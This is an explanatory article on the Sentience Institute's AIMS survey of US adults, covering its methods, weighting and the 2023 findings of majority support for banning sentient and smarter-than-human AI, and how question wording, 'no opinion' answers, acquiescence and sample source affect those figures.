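# The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey on banning sentient and smarter-than-human AI

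## What the AIMS survey is and how it was carried out

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a repeated online survey of adults in the United States. It covers whether people see artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat, whether they think an AI could have feelings, how they think people should treat an AI that had feelings, and what they think governments should ban. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, began the survey in 2021.

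People mostly cite the survey for its 2023 findings that 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Institute, published both figures with Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024). Respondents counted as supporters if they at least somewhat agreed with a statement. The statement on sentient AI was "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and the one on smarter-than-human AI was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Respondents did not have to choose between a ban and another policy, and both percentages exclude people who said they had no opinion.

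Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis founded the Sentience Institute in June 2017 to expand the moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose interests count. In *Introducing Sentience Institute* (2017), they envisioned a society that fully considers the interests of every sentient being, whatever its species or substrate (the material a mind runs on). The Institute worked on farmed animals at first and took up artificial sentience in late 2020, a year before the first AIMS wave. According to its *Our Perspective*, the Institute takes a broadly utilitarian, long-term view and is concerned, among other things, that people could create enormous numbers of digital minds and then mistreat them.

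The Institute is an advocate as well as a pollster, but it would not clearly benefit from finding high support for bans. It wants people to extend moral concern to AIs that can feel, and its own researchers suspect that fear of AI reduces that concern. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the report behind the 69% and 63%, warned that continued attention to AI risk may come "at the cost of worsened prosocial human-AI relations". The Institute's outlook shows more in its choice of subject, since a commercial pollster in 2021 would probably not have asked about sentience in robots.

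### Two proposals behind the questions

The statement about sentience draws partly on the work of the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to produce artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He calls conscious experience on artificial hardware "synthetic phenomenology".

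Metzinger starts from the premise that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, and some of them might have experiences that they would avoid if they had the choice. Metzinger calls a vast increase in such experiences an "explosion of negative phenomenology", and he thinks it could be irrevocable. Nobody can say how likely it is, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to anything other than brains. He concludes that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size. Further research could justify lifting the ban before 2050 or extending it afterwards, but Metzinger concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might produce the first case of it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes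 the more basic objection that his argument rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands.

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), the report on the first wave, cites Metzinger's proposal as a partial inspiration for three statements supporting bans on developing sentience in robots/AIs, "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids". Unlike the proposal, the sentience statement has no end date or provision for review, and it does not mention suffering as the reason for the ban. People could therefore agree with it because they feared what sentient machines would do to people or what people would do to sentient machines. The first motive seems to have been more common in 2021, because agreement with the three statements was correlated with seeing AI as a threat but not with moral consideration for sentient AIs.

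The other proposal concerned danger to humans. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general. Its web page lists 31,810 signatures.

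Two months later the Sentience Institute began the 2023 supplement, a one-time survey on AI risk and regulation. Pauketat and colleagues reused three questions from a YouGov poll of 3 April. One asked about support for a six-month pause, and they asked it in two versions, one with the letter's warning and one with its critics' case for the benefits of AI research. They also wrote their own statements, and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, as a source of ideas for some of them. The statement on smarter-than-human AI goes well beyond the letter because it proposes a ban with no end date rather than a six-month delay. The 63% therefore doesn't measure support for what the letter's signatories asked for.

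### The waves

AIMS so far has three main waves with published results, which repeat the same core questions, and the supplement, which had its own questionnaire and sample.

| Survey | When | Respondents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wave 2021 | November to December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| Main wave 2023 | April to May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| 2023 supplement | May to July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |
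| Main wave 2024 | November to December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first two main waves, so the 2021 wave is a useful baseline from before the release. The second wave, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), used the same method as the first, except that it swapped the number codes for "never" and "already happened" in two forecasting questions. This does not affect the statements on bans. The results of the third wave came out in February 2026 in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which compared them with a sample of 1,510 people from the recruitment platform Prolific. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Institute ran another main wave and another supplement in 2025.

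Each wave of AIMS surveyed new people, so it can track changes in the population but not in individuals. If agreement with a statement rises by four points between waves, some people may have changed their minds, or the two samples may have happened to contain somewhat different people, and the earlier respondents can't be surveyed again to find out.

### Recruitment, weighting and open data

Respondents filled in the questionnaire online. They came from commercial opt-in panels, including Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo, which are made up of people who signed up to take online surveys rather than a random sample of the population. Recruiters used quotas so that respondents would resemble the country's population in age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income.

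The order of the questions differed between the main waves and the supplement. The main waves begin with questions about the moral consideration of AIs and questions about their place in society, in random order. Forecasts and background questions come later. In the supplement, questions about risk, safety and the development of AI came early, before those about the moral treatment of AIs, partly to keep the moral questions from influencing the other answers. Pauketat and colleagues contrast the "clear moral framing" of the main survey with the "clear risks and safety framing" of the supplement. Respondents to the two 2023 surveys therefore saw the same sentence about banning sentience in different contexts. That matters because the two surveys produced different percentages for it, and the 69% comes from the supplement.

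The questionnaire also contained an attention check, which in the supplement began as a remark on the history of robotics and ended with the instruction "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." This catches people who click at random but not people who agree with everything, who would pass without reading it. The second group is arguably more worrying in a survey made up largely of agree-disagree statements.

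Quotas never hit their targets exactly, so the researchers weighted the answers afterwards, counting some respondents more than others to match census figures. They used raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time. For age, say, it raises the weight of every age group with too few respondents and lowers the weight of every group with too many. It then does the same for gender, region and the rest. Each adjustment can slightly upset the earlier ones, so the process repeats until all six characteristics match. The targets came from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's continuing survey of households. The 2021 wave used estimates for 2017, both 2023 surveys used those for 2021, and the 2024 wave used those for 2023.

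Unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. The effective sample size measures this loss by dividing the number of respondents by the design effect, which equals 1 when everybody counts the same. In 2021 the design effect was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents gave an effective sample size of 942. In the three later samples it was between 1.02 and 1.07, a sign that the quotas had left little to correct. For a random sample, an effective size of 1,082 would mean a margin of error of about three percentage points. That margin applies to an opt-in sample only if its members think like other people of the same age, education and so on, because the weights do not directly adjust for political views, interest in technology or whatever else leads someone to join a survey panel.

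The survey's openness is a strength. The researchers registered their plans for each wave on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans and materials. For the 2021 wave, they registered the study in October and submitted an update in December to account for a change in the sampling, but the update was not approved until January 2022, just after data collection had ended. They also registered predictions, as ranges that they expected to be right 80% of the time. Pauketat and colleagues reported that the public showed more moral consideration for sentient AIs than the researchers had expected. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues released the data in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, and the analysis code is also public, so anyone can recompute the headline percentages on other assumptions.

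### Statements, definitions and answers

The statement on banning sentience appears in all three main waves and in the supplement. The statement on smarter-than-human AI comes from the supplement and has no equivalent in the main 2021 questionnaire. The supplement also includes the statement "I support a global ban on data centers that are large enough to train ...". The statements on sentience and data centers specify a global ban, but the one on smarter-than-human AI does not, so respondents could have had an American law or a treaty in mind.

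The survey defined some terms for respondents. Sentience was "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". "Robots/AIs" were "intelligent entities built by humans", a class that includes physical robots, ordinary problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future. These definitions make it fairly clear what the ban in the sentience statement would prevent, but not how anyone would detect sentience. In the 2024 main wave, 17% of respondents believed that sentient robots/AIs already existed and another 38% were not sure. To these people, a ban on "development" may have meant stopping something already under way.

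The supplement deliberately left "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined, because Pauketat and colleagues wanted to record how people react to the words without a researcher's definition. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the missing definitions make the 63% harder to use as evidence about a policy. "Smarter than humans" might suggest a machine that outdoes the best scientists at everything, or a chatbot that knows more facts than most people. One of the YouGov questions in the same survey offered the answer that AI is already more intelligent than people. The main survey also left "moral circle" and "welfare" undefined, and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledged that some of the moral concern in their results might come from people misunderstanding such terms.

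For each statement respondents chose from six levels: strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree, agree and strongly agree. The scale has no neutral middle. Anyone who did not want to take a side could pick a separate "no opinion" option, which the researchers included partly for people who think that sentient AI is impossible. The reports then calculate the percentage agreeing as

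(somewhat agree + agree + strongly agree) ÷ (all respondents − no opinion) × 100,

with every respondent counted at their weight. A person who somewhat agrees adds as much to the result as a person who strongly agrees.

Leaving out "no opinion" responses raises the percentages noticeably. In 2021, an average of about 15% of respondents chose "no opinion" on the three statements inspired by Metzinger. If the share was the same in the supplement, 69% of those with an opinion is about 59% of all respondents, and 63% is about 54%, so both would still be majorities. The reports also combine related statements into indices, such as an average score for caution towards AI. In the main waves, these indices count "no opinion" as the midpoint of a seven-point scale. For the YouGov questions in the supplement, the percentage supporting a six-month pause is a share of all respondents, including those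 who were unsure. Because the supplement's figures for bans leave out people with no opinion, the gap between those figures and the one for a pause doesn't measure how much more popular one policy is than the other.

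## What respondents said about bans and slowing down

Most respondents who had an opinion agreed with each proposal in the table below. The figures are the percentages who agreed, and a dash means the survey did not include the statement.

| Proposal | Main wave 2021 | Main wave 2023 | 2023 supplement | Main wave 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | 69.5% | 66% |
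| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | – | – | 62.9% | – |
| Global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI | – | – | 64.4% | – |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | – | – | 71.3% | – |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | – | – | 71.0% | – |

The widely quoted figure of 69% is 69.5% in the supplement. A Sentience Institute summary of the results gives it as 69% in one place and 70% in another.

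The average answers are less striking than the majorities. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the supplement's answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with a midpoint of 4. The mean was 4.66 for the ban on smarter-than-human AI, 4.64 for the ban on data centers and 4.82 for the ban on sentient AI. Support for slowing down was only slightly higher, at 4.88 for campaigns and 4.90 for regulation. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was close to 2 in every case. The public as a whole leaned towards these policies, but many people felt strongly on each side.

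Support for a ban and support for a slowdown differed by only about eight points, which is a little surprising because a ban is far more drastic. Perhaps many respondents were expressing a general wish for restraint and did not weigh one policy against the other. Another result in the supplement also suggests this. While 71% supported government regulation that slows down AI development, 37% agreed with the statement "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". These figures add up to 108%, so some people probably agreed with both.

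Respondents gave more moderate answers when asked directly about the pace of AI development. In the supplement, 48.9% of all respondents said it was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow, and about 19% were not sure. The 71% who supported regulation to slow AI is a share of only those with an opinion. If about 15% had no opinion, supporters made up about 60% of all respondents, so at least a tenth of the sample supported such regulation without saying that AI was moving too fast.

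The bans on mixing humans with machines had more support than the ban on sentient AI. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found 63.4% support for a ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and 64.6% for a ban on robot-human hybrids. In the supplement, the figures were 71% and 72%. The survey didn't define either term or ask people how they understood them. The Sentience Institute presumes, probably correctly, that respondents were thinking of futuristic cases rather than hearing aids or prosthetic limbs.

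### Has support grown?

AIMS measured support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI only once, in mid-2023, so it doesn't show whether that support has since risen or fallen.

In the survey's main waves, which are comparable with one another, support for banning sentient AI was 57.7% in 2021, 61.5% in 2023 and 66% in the next wave. Comparing the 2021 figure with the supplement's 69.5% makes the rise between 2021 and 2023 look like nearly twelve points instead of just under four. The Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, a press release on the 2023 surveys, makes this mistake easy because it gives the 69% and soon afterwards mentions a significant increase since 2021 in support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies".

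The change from 2021 to 2023 had a p-value of 0.046, meaning that if opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. The p-value is below the customary 0.05 threshold for significance, but Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices between the two waves. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about five results below 0.05.

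They therefore corrected for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among results declared significant. The standard procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each one by the number of tests divided by its rank. With 50 tests, it multiplies the tenth-smallest value by five. A last step keeps the adjusted values in order. Researchers who then use a threshold of 0.1 accept that about one in ten of the results they declare significant may be false alarms. The adjusted value for the sentience statement was 0.1005, just above the threshold.

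Such a narrow miss shouldn't carry much weight, since a value of 0.0995 would have been practically the same weak evidence. Pauketat and colleagues listed the rise among the "raw changes" and left the question of whether it was meaningful or lasting to future data. Only nine of their 93 comparisons passed the correction, including an increase in the perceived threat from AI. The press release may have referred to an index that averages several bans, which was tested in a smaller set with a milder correction, but it did not make this clear.

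The 2024 wave supplied the further data. In reporting it, however, Pauketat and colleagues tested the main sample against the one from Prolific, not against 2021, and advised caution about trends. A rough calculation can fill the gap. Taking 15% off the effective sample sizes of 942 and 1,023, for people with no opinion, leaves about 801 and 870. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically stray by chance, is then

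√(0.577 × 0.423 ÷ 801 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 870) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The observed rise of 8.3 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of around 0.0005 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 13 points. Even multiplying the p-value by 93, a much harsher correction than the one the researchers used, would give about 0.04.

This rough, unpublished calculation treats opt-in samples as if they were random, so it does not account for any change between 2021 and 2024 in the sort of person the panels attracted. The method does not seem to overstate the evidence, though. For the change from 2021 to 2023, it gives a p-value of about 0.1, weaker evidence than the published 0.046, probably because the published test used average answers on the full scale and not just the share agreeing. Support for banning sentient AI very likely did grow between 2021 and 2024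 among the kind of people these panels reach, although neither of the two steps in that increase is convincing by itself.

### What forecasters expected

In the 2021 AIMS survey, 57.7% of American adults agreed with a ban on sentient AI. The median forecaster on Metaculus, a website where users predict the answers to questions, had expected 24.4%, according to *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022).

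The forecasters made their predictions after the interviews but before the results came out. Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022) was open from 28 February to 13 March 2022 and drew 35 forecasters, the middle half of whom gave answers between 13% and 38%. The gap between the forecasts and the result may partly reflect how the percentage was calculated, since the result excluded people with no opinion and the question did not specify this. They made up 16.9% of respondents on this statement. Including them lowers the percentage agreeing to about 48%, which is short of a majority but still twice the median forecast.

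Forecasters underestimated sympathy for sentient AI as well as hostility to it. They expected 14.8% of respondents to support legal rights for sentient AIs, and 37.2% did. They expected 3.7% to call the welfare of AIs one of the most important social issues in the world, and 30.3% did. Their forecasts were too low for all four of the agree-disagree statements they considered, and slightly too high for the only question that offered "yes", "no" and "not sure", which was whether sentient AI is possible. Part of what they misjudged may have been how readily people agree with statements in a survey.

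The Institute's researchers registered 80% prediction ranges in advance for 77 results. About 62 of the results should have fallen within those ranges, but 53 did. Of the 24 misses, 18 were underestimates. The researchers were also not all predicting the same thing, because two of the four raters counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and two did not, according to Pauketat and colleagues.

### Why people support a ban on sentient AI

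The evidence on why people supported a ban on sentient AI is indirect, because none of the published AIMS questionnaires included a question on whether they wanted to protect people from the AI or spare the AI from suffering. The evidence comes mostly from an index of caution, which averages answers on banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.

Pauketat and colleagues found that caution in 2021 correlated with perceived threat but not with moral consideration. Cautious people were also less likely to expect the welfare of sentient AIs to become an important issue, or to think that anyone would need to campaign for it. More people supported a ban on creating sentient AIs than a ban on making them work without their consent. This would be surprising if concern for the AIs were the main motive, although respondents may simply have found the idea of a machine's consent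 odd.

Evidence from the 2023 main wave is weaker. Perceived threat rose significantly after 2021, while support for protecting sentient AIs fell slightly, but not significantly. Pauketat and colleagues saw a possible trade-off between the two. But these are changes in averages across different samples, so they can't show that the people who became more worried also became less sympathetic.

The supplement provides the clearest sign of a trade-off. Pauketat and colleagues found that caution, perceived threat and belief in existential risk went together, and that all three were negatively correlated with concern for how people treat AIs. These results are hard to compare directly with those from 2021 because most of the supplement's moral statements dropped the word "sentient". A person can care little about the treatment of robots in general and still care about any that could suffer. However,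 support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs was also negatively correlated with the risk attitudes, so the change of wording probably does not fully explain the result.

For 2024, Pauketat and colleagues published averages for these indices but not correlations between them. On average, respondents in the Prolific sample were less cautious and felt less threatened than those in the main sample, but they also showed less moral concern for AIs. This difference between the two groups complicates the idea of a trade-off between worry and sympathy.

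Bullock and colleagues used the supplement to compare support for bans with perceived risk. They averaged support for three bans (on smarter-than-human AI, large data centers and sentient AI). For perceived risk, they averaged agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Respondents who perceived more risk tended to support the bans more, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

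They then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to support among people who are alike on the others. Demographics and exposure to AI accounted for 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies brought this to 20%, and adding perceived risk brought it to 46%. With everything else equal, a person one standard deviation higher in perceived risk was 0.59 standard deviations higher in support for bans. This means that people who scored 1.6 points higher in perceived risk on the seven-point scale scored about one point higher in support. The link with support for slowing AI was a little weaker, at 0.49.

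Fear of extinction is probably only part of why respondents supported banning smarter-than-human AI. In the supplement, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, fewer than the 63% who supported the ban. Respondents agreed more strongly that AI may harm people in the United States or future generations.

People who trusted AI technologies were less likely to support bans. Support for bans had almost exactly zero correlation with Bullock and colleagues' index of government trust, and a negative correlation, −0.20, with the one question that asked directly about trust. They report that trust in government predicted more support, but it did so only when trust in companies and in AI was held constant. They suggest that people who believe in the regulator are more willing to ask for regulation. Since people who trust government, companies or AI tend to trust the other two as well,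 those who trust government most are not, in general, the strongest supporters of bans.

In all these results, perceived risk and support for bans were measured with agree-disagree statements in the same questionnaire, so people who agree with everything would create a correlation between the two. They can't be the whole explanation, because they would also have agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots", and trust in AI had a negative correlation with support for bans. Bullock and colleagues ran a statistical check for a shared source of bias and found no sign of a serious problem, but they concede that it is not definitive. They also say that their data cannot test cause and effect. Worry about AI may lead people to support a ban, or a general dislike of AI may cause both.

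The other two bans were also popular, and the ban on AI-enhanced humans drew more support than the ban on sentient AI. A wish to prevent new kinds of suffering hardly explains that difference, since an AI-enhanced human would presumably be sentient already. The Sentience Institute suggested several other motives, including general precaution, a preference for the status quo, a feeling that sentience belongs to humans, and prejudice against non-biological minds. These are conjectures, but most of them would explain support for all three bans.

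Still, many supporters of a ban also think sentient AIs deserve respect. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 81.6% that they deserve protection from people who would enjoy hurting them. In the 2023 main wave, 71% agreed about respect. If the same people had opinions on both the ban and respect in 2021, at least 32% of them must have wanted a ban on sentient AI and respect for any that exists. These views are compatible, and together they are roughly Metzinger's position. But someone who wants a ban only out of fear could also favor respect out of ordinary decency. The correlations make fear the likelier motive for most supporters, but to settle the question, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons, or run an experiment that gives some respondents an argument about danger and others an argument about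 suffering.

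## How wording, answer options and sample change the figures

Several comparisons within the AIMS data show roughly how much its percentages depend on the survey method. None of them directly tests the statement on smarter-than-human AI, so they are only a guide to the 63% figure. The evidence on the ban on sentient AI is better because the researchers tested the same statement in different questionnaires and with different panels.

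### People with no opinion

In 2021, 57.7% of respondents with an opinion supported a ban on sentient AI. Among all respondents, including those with no opinion, about 48% supported a ban and about 35% opposed it.

The later majorities are among people with an opinion, and they might not be majorities of all respondents if enough people had no opinion. If p is the percentage agreeing among people with an opinion, the majority disappears once the share of all respondents with no opinion exceeds 1 − 50/p. For the 61.5% who supported a ban on sentient AI in the 2023 main wave, that limit is 18.7%. It is 28.1% for the 69.5% in the supplement, and 20.5% for the 62.9% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

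In 2021, the average share of respondents with no opinion ranged from 11% on statements about the threat from AI to 18% on statements in support of sentient AIs, according to Pauketat and colleagues. Only 4% had no opinion on statements about animals and 5% on statements about the environment, so the higher shares for AI probably reflect an unfamiliar subject rather than a general reluctance to answer. If the shares with no opinion on AI were similar in 2023, a narrow majority supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

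The researchers handled "no opinion" answers inconsistently. In the indices, they counted these answers as the midpoint of the scale, partly because leaving people out could bias the results if those people differed systematically from everyone else. The percentages exclude people who gave no opinion, so they could be biased in the same way. Excluding them is defensible if the aim is to predict the result of a referendum, since people without a view might not vote.

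### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The best evidence of it in AIMS is that 71% of respondents agreed that they support regulation that slows AI, while 37% agreed that they oppose it. The two statements differ only in the verb, so nobody can consistently agree with both.

Suppose that everyone had an opinion on both statements. Let *a* be the percentage who consistently support regulation, *b* the percentage who consistently oppose it, *y* the percentage who agreed with both statements and *n* the percentage who disagreed with both. Then

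a + y = 71

b + y = 37

a + b + y + n = 100.

It follows that y − n = 8 and a − b = 34. At least 8% of respondents agreed with both statements, and the share could be much higher if many others disagreed with both. Either way, consistent supporters outnumber consistent opponents by 34 points. Dividing the inconsistent respondents equally between the two sides gives 67% support, which is the average of the 71% who agreed with the first statement and the 63% who disagreed with the second. This correction lowers the 71% figure by about four points.

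The 71% may need less correction than that. Some people who favor regulation may have answered the first statement correctly but misread "oppose" as "support" in the other, an easy mistake in a long questionnaire.

The average answers also suggest a modest effect. Bullock and colleagues included the "oppose" statement, reverse-scored, in their index of support for slowing AI. The index averaged 4.79 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for the two "support" statements alone. Their index of support for bans lacks this safeguard because all three of its statements are in favor of a ban.

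Among people with an opinion, the bans still have majority support after subtracting four points for acquiescence. The correction would have to be about 13 points to eliminate the majority for the ban on smarter-than-human AI. The margin is much smaller among all respondents. The table below applies the four-point correction to each figure and assumes that 15% of respondents had no opinion.

| Ban (2023 supplement) | Published | Corrected for acquiescence | As a share of all respondents | Both |
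|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 69.5% | 65.5% | 59.1% | 55.7% |
| Large data centers | 64.4% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Smarter-than-human AI | 62.9% | 58.9% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

These numbers are rough. The four-point correction comes from a statement about regulation and may be too small for the bans. People probably agree by default more often when a subject is unfamiliar, and a ban on artificial general intelligence is less familiar than government regulation. Still, opponents remain a minority in every column. With both adjustments, about 35% of all respondents would oppose the ban on smarter-than-human AI and 50% would support it.

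In another pair of questions from the supplement, 48% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 52% were worried that AI might wipe out humanity, according to the Sentience Institute. Many people worry about things they think are unlikely, so one would expect the second figure to be much higher. The agree-disagree format may have led some people to endorse more than they believed, although the 48%, unlike the 52%, also excludes people with no opinion.

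In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues raised the possibility that acquiescence had inflated moral concern for AIs. They were somewhat reassured that respondents also called AIs threatening and said that AIs should be subservient to humans. This is good evidence that people weren't just trying to look kind, but it does little to rule out acquiescence, because those were also agree-disagree statements, and people who agree with everything would have agreed with them too.

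The supplement contained a better check for careless agreement than the attention check, which couldn't detect it because the correct answer was "Agree". Among questions on whether respondents had heard of OpenAI, DeepMind, ChatGPT and other real names, Pauketat and colleagues placed three invented ones: "Talos Systems", "Amari" and "singular classifier". Someone who claims to know them is guessing, misremembering or saying yes out of habit. The check is imperfect because "singular classifier" sounds like a real technical term. Anyone can use the public data to recompute support for the bans without people who claimed to know the invented names, which would help to show how much of the support comes from careless agreement.

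### A pause, with reasons for and against

The questions about a six-month pause avoid some of these problems. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed the policy, rather than whether they agreed with a statement, and the percentages are shares of all respondents.

The survey had two versions of a question about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In one, respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In the other, they first read that critics of the letter calling for a pause expected AI research to "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 69.1% support with the warning and 65.9% with the critics' case, a difference of only 3.2 points. The Sentience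 Institute's summary quotes the higher figure, which rounds to 69%, the same as support for banning sentient AI.

Support for a six-month pause did not depend much on whether people read the warning or the critics' case. The test was mild, though. The critics' case mentioned the general benefits of research but not what would be lost by waiting six months, and only the version with the warning mentioned a large number of experts. Respondents also seem to have answered both versions, so some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

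An argument about the costs of a pause might have changed more people's answers. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists a Rethink Priorities poll in which, after reading messages from both sides, 51% of respondents supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. That poll also differed in its question and sample, so its lower support can't be attributed to the messages alone.

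Even so, the pause has the firmest majority of any policy in the supplement. Its lower figure is 65.9% with unsure respondents included, while support for regulation that slows AI is only about 60% on the same basis, before any correction for acquiescence.

### The same statement in two questionnaires

In 2023, the statement on banning sentient AI drew 61.5% agreement in the main wave and 69.5% in the supplement, which began about a month later and used the same recruitment method.

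Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 8-point gap. Using the effective sample sizes, again reduced by 15% to exclude people with no opinion, the gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the samples are treated as random, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 12 points. The two groups also seem to have held similar views about sentience itself, since about a fifth of each believed that some existing AIs were sentient.

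The other questions are the most likely cause. In the main wave, the statement was one of twelve about policy, nine of which proposed protections for AIs, such as legal rights, welfare standards or limits on medical experiments. Someone who has just considered whether AIs deserve rights may be less inclined to ban them, or may see the ban as another way to protect them. In the supplement, many respondents had probably just considered whether AI would wipe out humanity. Many of the supplement's other statements omit the word "sentient", which makes it harder to compare the two framings cleanly.

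News may also have contributed. While the supplement was in the field, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement by leading AI researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But any lasting rise in support from events in mid-2023 should have appeared in the next main wave, which used the original questionnaire a year and a half later. Support in that wave was 66%, 3.5 points lower than in the supplement. That difference could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that context mattered more than news. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one questionnaire or the other would separate the two effects.

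The figure for smarter-than-human AI comes only from the questionnaire that focused on risk. If that questionnaire raised support for banning sentient AI by several points, it may well have done the same for banning smarter-than-human AI. The lower figure for sentient AI is not necessarily the true one, though, because neither questionnaire closely resembles the debate that would precede a real ban. In that debate, people would hear a great deal about the risks of AI, but also hear from companies and researchers who opposed the ban.

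### Usual panels and Prolific

The AIMS reports call their samples nationally representative, which for opt-in panels means only that the respondents match the adult population on the six census characteristics. Not every adult had a known chance of selection, and people who join survey panels may think differently about AI from people who don't. The three-point margin of error does not cover any such difference.

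The choice of panel can affect the figures. In the 2024 wave, support for a ban on sentient AI was 66% in the usual panels and 57% in a comparison sample from Prolific, a gap three times the nominal margin of error. Pauketat and colleagues used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and race.

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. With samples of this size, even a fairly small difference is statistically significant, so that figure doesn't show how large the differences were. On the index of caution, which includes the ban on sentient AI, the Prolific sample scored about a third of a point lower on the seven-point scale.

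An obvious explanation is that Prolific attracts different people. Its users were more liberal, less religious and more knowledgeable about AI than people in the usual panels. Among Prolific users, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the usual panels. Only 6% had a household income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% in the usual panels and 39% in the census figures. Weighting could not remove all these differences because the researchers adjusted the Prolific sample only for age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

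Yet these differences explain very little of the gap. Pauketat and colleagues used a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into two parts. One is the part expected from the groups' different make-up, given how characteristics such as age, politics and exposure to AI relate to the answers, and the other is the remainder. For caution, make-up accounted for 7.6% of the gap, or about 0.02 points out of 0.31. Exposure to AI alone accounted for 22.4%, but other characteristics, including income, partly offset this.

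For perceived threat, the figure was −40.1%. Based on their characteristics, Prolific users should have felt somewhat more threatened by AI than people in the usual panels, but they felt less threatened, so adjusting for those characteristics would have widened the gap.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific can't readily replace a nationally representative sample on this subject. This is fair practical advice, since the usual panels match the census better, but the comparison doesn't establish that 66% is closer to the truth than 57%. Both samples consist of volunteers. If age, income, politics and experience with AI hardly explain why the two samples' answers differ, matching the census on some of these characteristics doesn't guarantee that either sample reflects public opinion.

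Acquiescence may explain part of the difference between the samples. The Prolific sample scored lower on caution and perceived threat, but also on support for activism on behalf of sentient AIs and concern for how people treat them. Those attitudes do not obviously belong together, but a weaker tendency to agree with statements would lower all of them. Prolific has a reputation for good data, so its users may read the statements more carefully. Acquiescence can't be the full explanation, because they also attributed less mind to current AIs on a scale from 0 to 100 that did not involve agreeing with anything. If it is part of the explanation, the usual panels overstate support for a ban, and subtracting both the nine-point gap and the four-point correction for acquiescence would count some of the same effect twice.

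Opinion leans the same way in both samples. The 57% is still a majority of those with an opinion, though it would be only about 48% of all respondents if 15% had none. AIMS has not tested the statement on smarter-than-human AI with a Prolific sample, so it is not known whether the 63% would fall as far.

### What respondents took "AGI" to mean

The supplement did not define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but respondents' forecasts give a clue to how they understood it. Excluding people who thought a given technology would never arrive, the median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

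Respondents expected AGI to arrive three years before human-level AI. That gap makes little sense if "AGI" means a system that can do roughly everything a person can, which is how many researchers use the term. Respondents seem to have had something weaker in mind, perhaps a program that can handle many kinds of task but not as well as a person. The Sentience Institute similarly interprets the answers as a forecast that AI will first become general and then reach human and superhuman ability.

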